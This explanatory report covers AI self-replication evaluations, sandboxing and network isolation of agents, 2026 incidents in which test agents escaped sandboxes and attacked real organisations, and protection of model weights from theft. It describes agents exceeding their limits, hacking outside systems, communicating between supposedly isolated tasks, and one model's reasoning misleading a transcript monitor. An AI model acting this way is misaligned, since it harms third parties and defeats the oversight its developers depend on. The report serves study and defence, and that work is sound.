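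Models have quickly become better at the individual steps of self-replication. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by the summer of 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models were still better at acquiring money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping control of them. The institute considered real-world success unlikely at that point because the tasks are simplified and a real agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

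### Copying without being told to

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to measuring models' inclination to replicate. They put agents in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which software starts, stops and moves copies of programs. Many companies run their websites this way. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent had to handle heavy demand, and its instructions didn't mention replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar design and divides each run into four milestones: noticing the problem, forming the intention to replicate, starting a replica, and checking that it has solved the problem. More than half of the models in that study tried to replicate under operational pressure.

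The February 2026 edition of the Shanghai report made the agent's position more precarious. An automated process kept shrinking the agent's own service to free up resources, and the agent had instructions to keep the service available. Starting more instances inside the same deployment (the group that the cluster manages as one unit) didn't help for long, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that the process wasn't shrinking. These are the results for seven of the 21 model variants:

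| Model | Started another instance | Escaped to a separate deployment | Went beyond three instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

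Eighteen of the 21 variants started at least one extra instance in some runs, but only seven ever escaped. Many of the others kept enlarging the deployment that the process was shrinking. Some that escaped failed to detect that they had finished, so they created more deployments.

The agent's behavior in these runs can be explained by its instructions and permissions, though *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes the runs in terms of survival and existential threat. The agent had orders to keep a service running and permission to manage the cluster, and a competent human administrator would also have moved the service. The experiment shows that an agent can replicate in the course of an ordinary job, without any wish to survive, if its permissions allow it. The test made replication unusually easy, since the cluster could start a new instance with one command. For the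 closed models, the new instance can't have contained the weights, because the researchers didn't have those weights. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In all these tests the agent already had access to the machine that would receive the copy. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested agents without that access. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to find a weakness in a web application on another machine, use it to gain control of the machine, transfer the weights and harness, and start an inference server there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

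| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
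| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open-weight | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open-weight | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The researchers exclude refusals from their headline rates, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and the largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124. Excluding refusals is reasonable for a test of capability, and it is realistic because an attacker can reword the request until the model complies or train the refusals out of an open-weight model. But the lower rate, which includes refusals, is the right measure of how often GPT-5.4 completed the task when told to.

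The older Claude models failed at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but finished copying the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 also took control in all 37 of its runs and copied the weights in 32, but produced only 6 working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 compliant runs and produced 29 working copies. Most of the improvement therefore came in routine system administration, such as moving large files and getting a server to start.

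A copy can also make further copies. In one run, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and successive copies did the same in Finland and then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and then the researchers stopped it. This shows that a chain is possible, but one run can't establish a success rate. In separate laboratory trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 9% of attempts at the second step succeeded. At the third step, 6% succeeded, excluding attempts the model refused.

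As a rough model, suppose each copy makes *n* attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Each copy then leaves *np* successors on average, and the population grows only if *np* is greater than 1. That takes four attempts per copy at a 33% success rate and 17 at 6%. Copies would have enough time for these attempts, since a successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes and the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder.

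The supply of suitable machines would very likely limit self-replication on the real internet. Each test machine had a single easy weakness, no firewall for its web application and no intrusion detection, and it kept login details where real websites rarely leave them. It also had the right GPUs, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Few machines on the real internet have such GPUs, and the agent would have to find one it could also break into. The researchers expect this to be the main bottleneck. Their rates are best read as success rates once an agent has found a poorly defended machine of the right kind. The tested models are also no longer the newest, so today's models would probably do better on the same test.

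### What the results mean for a guarded closed model

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can copy itself. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers that the agent can't read, so the researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents Qwen weights instead. Each successful run left behind a Qwen model, which would then have had to continue the chain at Qwen's own success rate, 19% on this target.

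To replicate fully, a closed model would first have to get its weights past the security protecting them. The experiment skipped that step, and *RepliBench* found in 2025 that models were weak at it when the defences were realistic. A leading model's weights would also take up far more than 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine might need specialised hardware. Palisade's rates don't measure how likely a model is to overcome these barriers.

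If an agent somehow obtained its weights and a suitable machine, a developer could no longer count on it failing to install them. Containment therefore depends more on guarding the weights file and limiting what the agent can reach.

A closed agent could also leave its own weights behind and install an open-weight model elsewhere, as the Claude and GPT agents did. Even perfect protection of the closed model's weights would not prevent this, and cutting the original agent off from its server would not stop the model it had installed. The substitute may be good enough for a person who wants to spread a computer worm. If an agent were acting on its own initiative, the substitute would carry on the agent's instructions but lack its full abilities. Whether that is a poor sort of replication or a different kind of escape is partly a matter of definition.

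### Reproduction by training

A model can also reproduce without copying any weight file. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny models of roughly 10,000 to 1.2 million weights that do little except output one text. The text contains the program that builds and trains a new model, and is also the new model's training data. The new model learns to output the same text, and the cycle repeats. In a line of three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 outputs were exact copies. The rest contained errors, which descendants could inherit if the errors didn't stop them from replicating. In a population competing for computing power, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations.

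These models know almost nothing, so Hintze also tried the idea on Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model. The parent generated a large body of text, and the child, which began with random weights, was trained by distillation to match the parent's predictions on it. After 2 billion tokens, the child passed on the replication program almost perfectly but had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on a set of benchmarks. The process took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU, or three on a consumer graphics card.

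For now, this is a poor way for a capable model to spread. The parent was too small to write the replication program, so Hintze had to train it to output one, and the surrounding software ran the program and handled the sampling. Larger models can write such programs (five leading models and two open-weight ones produced working versions), but training a faithful child of a large model would cost far more than copying a file, and Hintze considers it technically and economically infeasible at present. Still, a barrier designed to stop large files from moving would not stop this kind of replication.

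### Replication in developers' safety rules

Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the role of replication in their safety rules while success rates were rising. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the changes up to May 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, originally listed autonomous replication as one of the capabilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter level of protection. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

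OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework. The original version classified self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. Version 2, from 2025, moved self-replication from the categories OpenAI tracks to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

A threshold for replication is hard to set. If a developer bases it on component skills, nearly every good coding agent will cross it, including agents with no access to any weights. If the developer tests the complete process instead, the result depends heavily on how easy the target is, as Palisade's results show. But by setting a threshold, a developer commits in advance to a response, which is useful when scores can rise from 6% to 81% in nine months. Without one, a high replication score doesn't oblige Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards or OpenAI to hold back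 a release, though a result in another category still might.

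## Isolating a running agent from machines, networks and credentials

To keep a running agent from copying model weights or installing a model on another machine, a developer has to block its access to the weights and to spare machines while leaving it enough access to do its job. Most of the techniques are older than AI agents, because cloud companies have long had to run strangers' programs side by side. Even so, agents reached outside systems during several tests in 2026. In the main cases below, they used a network connection that somebody had provided on purpose or left open by mistake.

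### What separating the server from the tools achieves

When only text passes between the inference server and the sandbox, an agent that searches every folder it can reach will find its project and some tools, but no weights. This rules out the kind of copying the Fudan team measured, where the weights were in the agent's own folder.

But the agent's commands can still do whatever the sandbox's permissions allow, which may include installing an open-weight model instead. The model's text can also compromise the software that handles it, so OpenAI now isolates programs exposed to that risk as well as those that run the model's code. The separation also depends on the security of the network between the two sides. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported its sandboxes. A sandbox inside the developer's own data centre may be much closer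 to the weights than one on a customer's laptop.

### Walls around the commands

The operating system's *kernel* is the core software that controls files, memory and network connections. Programs request access to these through *system calls*. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel they expose to the agent's programs.

A *container* gives a group of programs its own view of the machine. On Linux, the kernel gives them a separate set of files, processes and network connections, and can limit the memory and processor time they use. Containers run nearly all Linux software and barely slow it down. They protect well against clumsy code but less well against hostile code, because the programs still make their system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other container on it.

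gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts another kernel in between. It is an ordinary program (hence the term *user-space kernel*) that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited range of calls to the real kernel. Hostile code would usually have to find a flaw in gVisor and then another in that narrower range. The host kernel is still shared, but it is harder to get at. The price is speed, because each system call takes longer. Installing packages and compiling software can involve thousands of small files, so coding agents do a lot of the work that suffers most. Some programs that need unusual kernel features don't run at all.

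A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host. Traditional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services released in 2018 to run customers' short-lived programs, provides only a handful of virtual devices. Agache and colleagues reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that a machine starts in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. Virtual machines on the same host still share the software that manages them and the physical processor, where differences in timing can leak information. Firecracker has traditionally not supported GPUs, which makes it less suitable for machine-learning work but helps prevent replication.

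### Limits on networks, credentials and spending

An *allowlist* for outgoing traffic blocks every destination that isn't on it. A *proxy*, a relay that all the sandbox's traffic must go through, can enforce the list from outside, so code in the sandbox can't edit the rules. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes two independent layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

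An agent restricted to an allowlist of network destinations can still misuse the destinations on it. If the list includes a website where anyone can post, the agent can post there. If it includes an internal service with its own internet connection, a flaw in that service can give the agent the same connection. Allowlists also make agents less useful, because a coding agent often needs to look up an error message or fetch a new library. OpenAI's compromise for high-risk work is a service that supplies stored copies of internet material only for tasks that need it.

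Agents may also need passwords and keys, for example to read a private code repository. A *short-lived credential* expires after minutes or hours, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. A careful developer also restricts it to a few actions. Until it expires, the agent can do everything the credential permits. It is safer to keep the credential outside the sandbox and have the proxy attach it to approved requests. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep even the keys to the model's own API out of the test environment. The difficulty is mostly administrative, because somebody has to decide which permissions each task needs, and people in a hurry tend to grant too many. These measures don't protect credentials that other people have left exposed. In July, OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet.

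*Quotas* cap an agent's processor time, disk space, spending or number of parallel runs. They don't isolate the agent, and it can still do a good deal of harm that needs few resources. But they should hinder replication more than most kinds of misbehaviour, because a copy needs disk space and hardware.

Time limits may also help by limiting how much an agent reasons. OpenAI found that the more reasoning its agents did, the more likely they were to join the unauthorised activity that led to the July break-in. The runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to a later assessment by Anthropic. A two-hour limit would have ended all of them early, though not necessarily before they did harm. It would also rule out many of the long tasks that make agents useful.

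### One coding task, from request to result

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a test that fails every 29 February. A cautious set-up might work like this:

1. The harness starts a new virtual machine with a copy of the shop's code, 20 gigabytes of disk space, no GPU and a one-hour time limit. It sends the request to the inference server, using an API key that never enters the virtual machine.
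2. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them in the virtual machine and sends back the error message.
3. The tests need a date library. The virtual machine fetches it through a proxy whose allowlist has a single entry, an internal store of software packages.
4. The model tries to open a web forum where someone has discussed the same error. The proxy refuses, the harness reports the refusal, and the model carries on without the page.
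5. The model edits two files and runs the tests again, and they pass.
6. The harness copies out the edits and submits them for review. Its credential lasts ten minutes and can only propose changes to this one repository.
7. The harness deletes the virtual machine, along with anything the agent installed there. The programmer reads the edits and accepts them.

An agent in this position would have little success replicating itself. It can't reach its own weights, and the allowlist excludes the sites that host open-weight models. Even if the package store contained the 119-gigabyte Qwen model from Palisade's experiments, the file wouldn't fit on the disk. The agent also has no account or money to rent another machine.

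The package store deserves the most suspicion, because every sandbox uses it and it probably has to contact the outside world to stay up to date. The other gap comes after the programmer approves the edits, which will then run on the shop's own servers, with the shop's passwords and internet connection and none of the limits above. If the programmer approves the edits without reading them, the agent's code bypasses all of the isolation.

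### Four failures in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents under test or in training had gone beyond their assigned limits.

| Where and when | Internet access intended | What gave the agents more | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | None, apart from a software package service | Unknown flaws in that shared service | Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers |
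| Anthropic, discovered in July and August | None | A misconfigured test environment | 4 incidents in 7 runs |
| AISI, July | Open | Nothing, since the access was deliberate | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI, September | None | A configuration error | One research model gained limited access |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents running without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products as they worked through ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The company intended the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board, and 93% of the exercises they discussed there came from those 198. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, but the company did not grasp how serious it was until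 a security alert on 19 July.

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that those machines can reach. It is also building tools to stop evaluations across the company. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions during tool-using training and tests of its more capable models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. The company believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing how this incident had happened.

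OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

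Anthropic later discovered a fourth incident, dating from January. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The company also withdrew part of its original explanation, that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later found that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

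The delay in detection is as worrying as the open connection. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. It also argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found the January case only in August, which strengthens that criticism.

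Anthropic paused the affected kinds of testing and now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asks them to have the model look for a way out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to check that each exercise is solvable. In Anthropic's own test environments, a new classifier blocks suspicious commands before they run. This live monitoring reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents when Anthropic tested it retrospectively. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

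AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models inside virtual machines. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that the tests would show what a capable attacker could do. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but some used the internet connection to target real people and organisations. A virtual machine protects the host it runs on but does very little to protect anyone else if its network connection is open. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions against outsiders, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert. It is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and staff will have to justify internet access for each test.

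The September incident was smaller. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes it to a configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

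Clearer instructions also make agents less likely to test their limits. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models attacked out-of-scope systems over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, set some impossible tasks and left tempting files and passwords outside. Mythos 5 went after these in 25.8% of scenarios. With explicit rules and a way to report problems, the figure fell to 0.1%, though two of the models tested completed about 9% fewer tasks. Such instructions take little effort to add and are probably worth the lost work, but unlike technical barriers, they depend on the model's cooperation.

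Outsiders can't yet check most of these explanations. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and the median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

### Cutting the connection completely

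OpenAI responded to its September incident by training its most capable models with no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. *Full disconnection* means that nobody has to decide which destinations are safe, because the model can't reach any. It also reduces usefulness more than any other barrier. A model that will later work on the live web has to practise on copies of it, and customers can't disconnect an agent that sends emails or books flights for them.

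Disconnection is also hard in practice. After the July incident, OpenAI cut most of its training systems' connections but kept some to services that collect measurements, store logs and check identities. It then set teams of agents to look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. The agents also escaped sandboxes and found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI patched the flaws it found and tightened the network further. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

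One outside review suggests caution about the monitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

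### Reasoners with no tools

Instead of restricting the network, a developer could take away the agent's tools. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an *Oracle AI*, a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions. A present-day model with no harness, used through a plain text box, is roughly an Oracle AI. It can't run commands, so it can't copy a file or start a server, but it is also far less useful. The programmer in the example above would have to run every command by hand and paste back the results, which is tolerable for one failing test but impractical for a task with hundreds of steps.

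One objection is that people act on the answers. A programmer who pastes a model's commands into a terminal without reading them executes them just as a harness would. The answers might also be manipulative, and a sufficiently capable system might persuade its users to give it more access. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

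One reply is that a person in the middle can refuse, as the maintainer did in AISI's incident. This works as long as the person understands what the answer would do, and it gets weaker as answers become longer and more technical.

Another reply is to remove any reward for influencing the reader. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way to do this in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). For each question, a random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Training scores the answer only in those cases, by comparing it with what later happens:

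$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=P(H)\,\mathbb{E}[S(a,y)\mid H]$$

Here *H* is the event that the answer is hidden, *a* is the answer, *y* is the real outcome and *S* measures how well they match. Suppose the question is next month's wheat price and the device hides 1% of answers. People can use the other 99%, but the device can't raise its score by moving the market, because only the hidden forecasts are scored. The method needs questions whose outcomes someone can check later. Its forecasts also describe a world in which nobody saw them, so they are less useful when a warning would change events, as in an epidemic.

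Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a more ambitious design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their *Scientist AI* would have one component that generates theories to explain the available data and another that answers questions by weighing those theories:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, data})=\sum_T P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},T)\,P(T\mid\text{data})$$

The formula adds up the predictions of the theories *T*, weighting each by how probable the data makes that theory. The formula does not depend on what happens after someone reads the answer, so a system that computed it exactly would have no reason to manipulate anyone. A real system would only approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the approximation should improve with more computing power. In 2025 this was a research proposal, with no working system at the scale of the leading models.

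Both replies deal with manipulation, but an honest answer can also do harm, for instance by correctly explaining how to break into a server. To prevent such harm, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Anthropic's new classifier also sits between the model's decision and the command. The hope is that a system built to explain evidence would treat an agent's claim to be in a simulation as more evidence to explain, and so be harder to persuade than the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning would have misled.

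Withholding tools is also hard to enforce once a developer sells access. Someone can ask a tool-free model which command is most likely to fix a failing test, run that command, paste in the output and ask again. A short program can automate this loop, which turns the model into an agent. The developer may forbid this in its terms of use, but the API requests contain only text and look much like those from a person typing.

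## Protecting weight files from theft

Developers also have to guard their weights against human thieves. The thief could be a hobbyist, a criminal gang, an employee with a grudge or a foreign intelligence service, and a defence that stops one may barely slow another. Security experts largely agree on how to protect weights from the weaker attackers, but they disagree about whether anyone can protect them from the most capable states while researchers and customers use the model every day. Outsiders have little evidence of how well developers protect their weights now.

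### Who might take the weights, and how

RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary computer break-ins, such as exploiting a flaw in out-of-date software, guessing a password or finding an unsecured copy of the file. An attacker can also bribe or threaten an employee, coach a spy to get hired, gain influence over the company as an investor, or send in armed men. Attackers have already used most of the 38 methods against real targets. Some of the equipment is cheap, including a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

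The specialists rated how feasible each method was for attackers of different strengths. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them. The ratings may understate what states can do, because most of their operations never become public.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines a security level to withstand each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The resources in this table come from RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced in 2026.

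| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity besides the password; a log of access to sensitive files; a yearly internal review |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encryption with separately managed keys; break-in tests by an outside firm |
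| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A few central storage sites; interfaces that resist copying; approval by at least two people |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's help, a year, up to $10 million | Storage physically separate from other systems; no phones or laptops nearby; a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; armed guards; nobody works on the system alone |

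The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ partly in the priority attackers give to the operations each level should withstand. SL4 should withstand the kind of operation that the leading states can each run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 should withstand the few that matter most to them.

RAND decided which measures each security level requires by consulting experts, not by attacking real systems, so the levels are informed estimates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

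A high security level in one area doesn't make up for a low level in another. Excellent encryption won't help if an employee with the keys takes a bribe, and the threat model doesn't include insiders until SL3.

### Where copies arise

A model's weights first exist in the training cluster, spread across the memory of many processors. Engineers save copies at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. Many versions may therefore exist before the model is finished, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the final one.

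Encryption can protect the finished weight file in storage as long as the keys are safe. Researchers then retrain the model, test it and study its internals, and they may copy the weights to another server for convenience without anyone keeping track. Some weights were still on researchers' own laptops in 2025, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group that works on the highest security level.

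Deployment creates more copies of the weights, because each group of inference servers needs them in memory. An intruder or the staff who administer a server may be able to read them there. When another organisation runs the model on its own premises, the developer also depends on that organisation's physical security and staff.

RAND's SL2 requires the developer either to prevent unprotected copies of the weights or to search its network for them regularly. The stricter SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and deployment, but only in a few centrally managed places, so researchers can't simply make another. Most other protections depend on central storage, because guarding the main copy is useless if a thief can take a forgotten copy elsewhere.

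### Using weights without being able to copy them

RAND requires copy-resistant interfaces from SL3 upwards, and their design depends on the type of user. For customers, a text-only API can be enough. Researchers who fine-tune the model could have two functions that use the weights without returning them. One takes an input and returns the results from the model's final layer, and the other takes the error signal at that layer and returns the corresponding signal at the input.

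Such an interface is hard to design because even a function that returns only one weight at a given position could let a thief rebuild the file by calling it billions of times. RAND also warns against letting engineers choose any loss function they like, because they could use the results to extract the weights.

Some research needs freer access. Popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals read the weights directly, so they fail the SL3 test. RAND suggests either capping how much data can leave the server or letting researchers work freely in a room with no network connection, no usable ports, and no electronic devices going in or out. People could then take away only what they can remember or write down. The room is expensive, though, and as electronics shrink, it will be harder to be sure nobody has brought a device in.

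RAND's SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 may use the isolated room, and 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces would ease this dispute, because the number of people using the weights matters less if few of them can take the file.

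The software that guards the weights needs similar protection, or a thief could rewrite it. At least two people have to approve any change. This fails if engineers can force a change through in an emergency or edit the files directly, so RAND requires the developer to block both. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, because an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight.

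Two-person approval also helps against dishonest staff, and an *insider-threat programme* is meant to identify them earlier. RAND's version includes background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. A US Defense Department study found that colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. Reporting is therefore worthwhile, but a company that relied on colleagues' suspicions would probably miss many thieves. A developer can also plant a fake weight file that raises an alarm when someone opens it, though many experts doubt that this works.

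RAND expects some defences to fail, and so asks for several *independent layers*, each of which should hold even if all the others have fallen. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker gets through any one layer with probability *q*, and the layers really are independent, the chance of getting through all *n* is:

$$P(\text{theft})=q^{\,n}$$

With *q* at 30%, two layers leave a 9% chance of theft, four leave 0.8% and eight leave less than 0.01%. Real layers often share an administrator, a piece of software or something else, so one bribe or one unknown flaw could open several at once, and the true chance of theft would be higher, perhaps much higher.

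### A draft standard for the highest level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out more detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies. The group's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

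The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare. It supplements ten families of controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, including access control, personnel, physical protection and supply chains. Its scope is wider than that of RAND's levels, as it covers sabotage as well as theft and extends protection to research, software, the data that goes into models and the outputs they produce. It focuses on a developer close to automating its own AI research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale to customers.

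A researcher at such a company would enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in, and work in a windowless room with radio shielding and no wireless devices. The network would have no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in *weight enclaves*, further isolated parts of that network, each inside a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in the enclaves, so the researcher couldn't run improvised code there. Quick experiments, including those that AI models write and run, would take place in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels could enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

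A developer can't add most of this quickly. Builders have to put the shielding into the walls, floor and ceiling. Chip makers have to build security features into a processor before they finalise its design, so a developer has to request them long before it can buy the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to start now, even those that may never need SL5.

A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a company's checks would be good enough against a top intelligence service. Their draft also requires screening all outside data for material designed to corrupt a model, though they admit that nobody can yet detect such material reliably.

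### What developers say about their own protection

Anthropic's public documents show more about its plans than about its current defences. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the company's priorities, but the roadmap's goals are not binding. Anthropic's commitments have also become looser. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy made RAND's SL4 security level a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some of its earlier commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. However, GovAI found that Anthropic had not weakened any of its existing protections, and the company promised to match competitors' measures that are more effective and cost about the same.

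Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also includes regular risk reports and rules for external reviews of them. Anthropic says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. This is better than a company assessing itself, but reviewing a report doesn't test security the way an attempt to steal the weights would.

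OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head and a former head at Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. It also doesn't show how well any of those companies protects its own weights.

The available outside assessments are rough. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. She based this estimate on her dealings with the companies, not on an audit. Her estimate is broadly consistent with the unverified Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic. If both are right, the leading developers have some protection against criminals and insiders but shouldn't expect to withstand a determined state.

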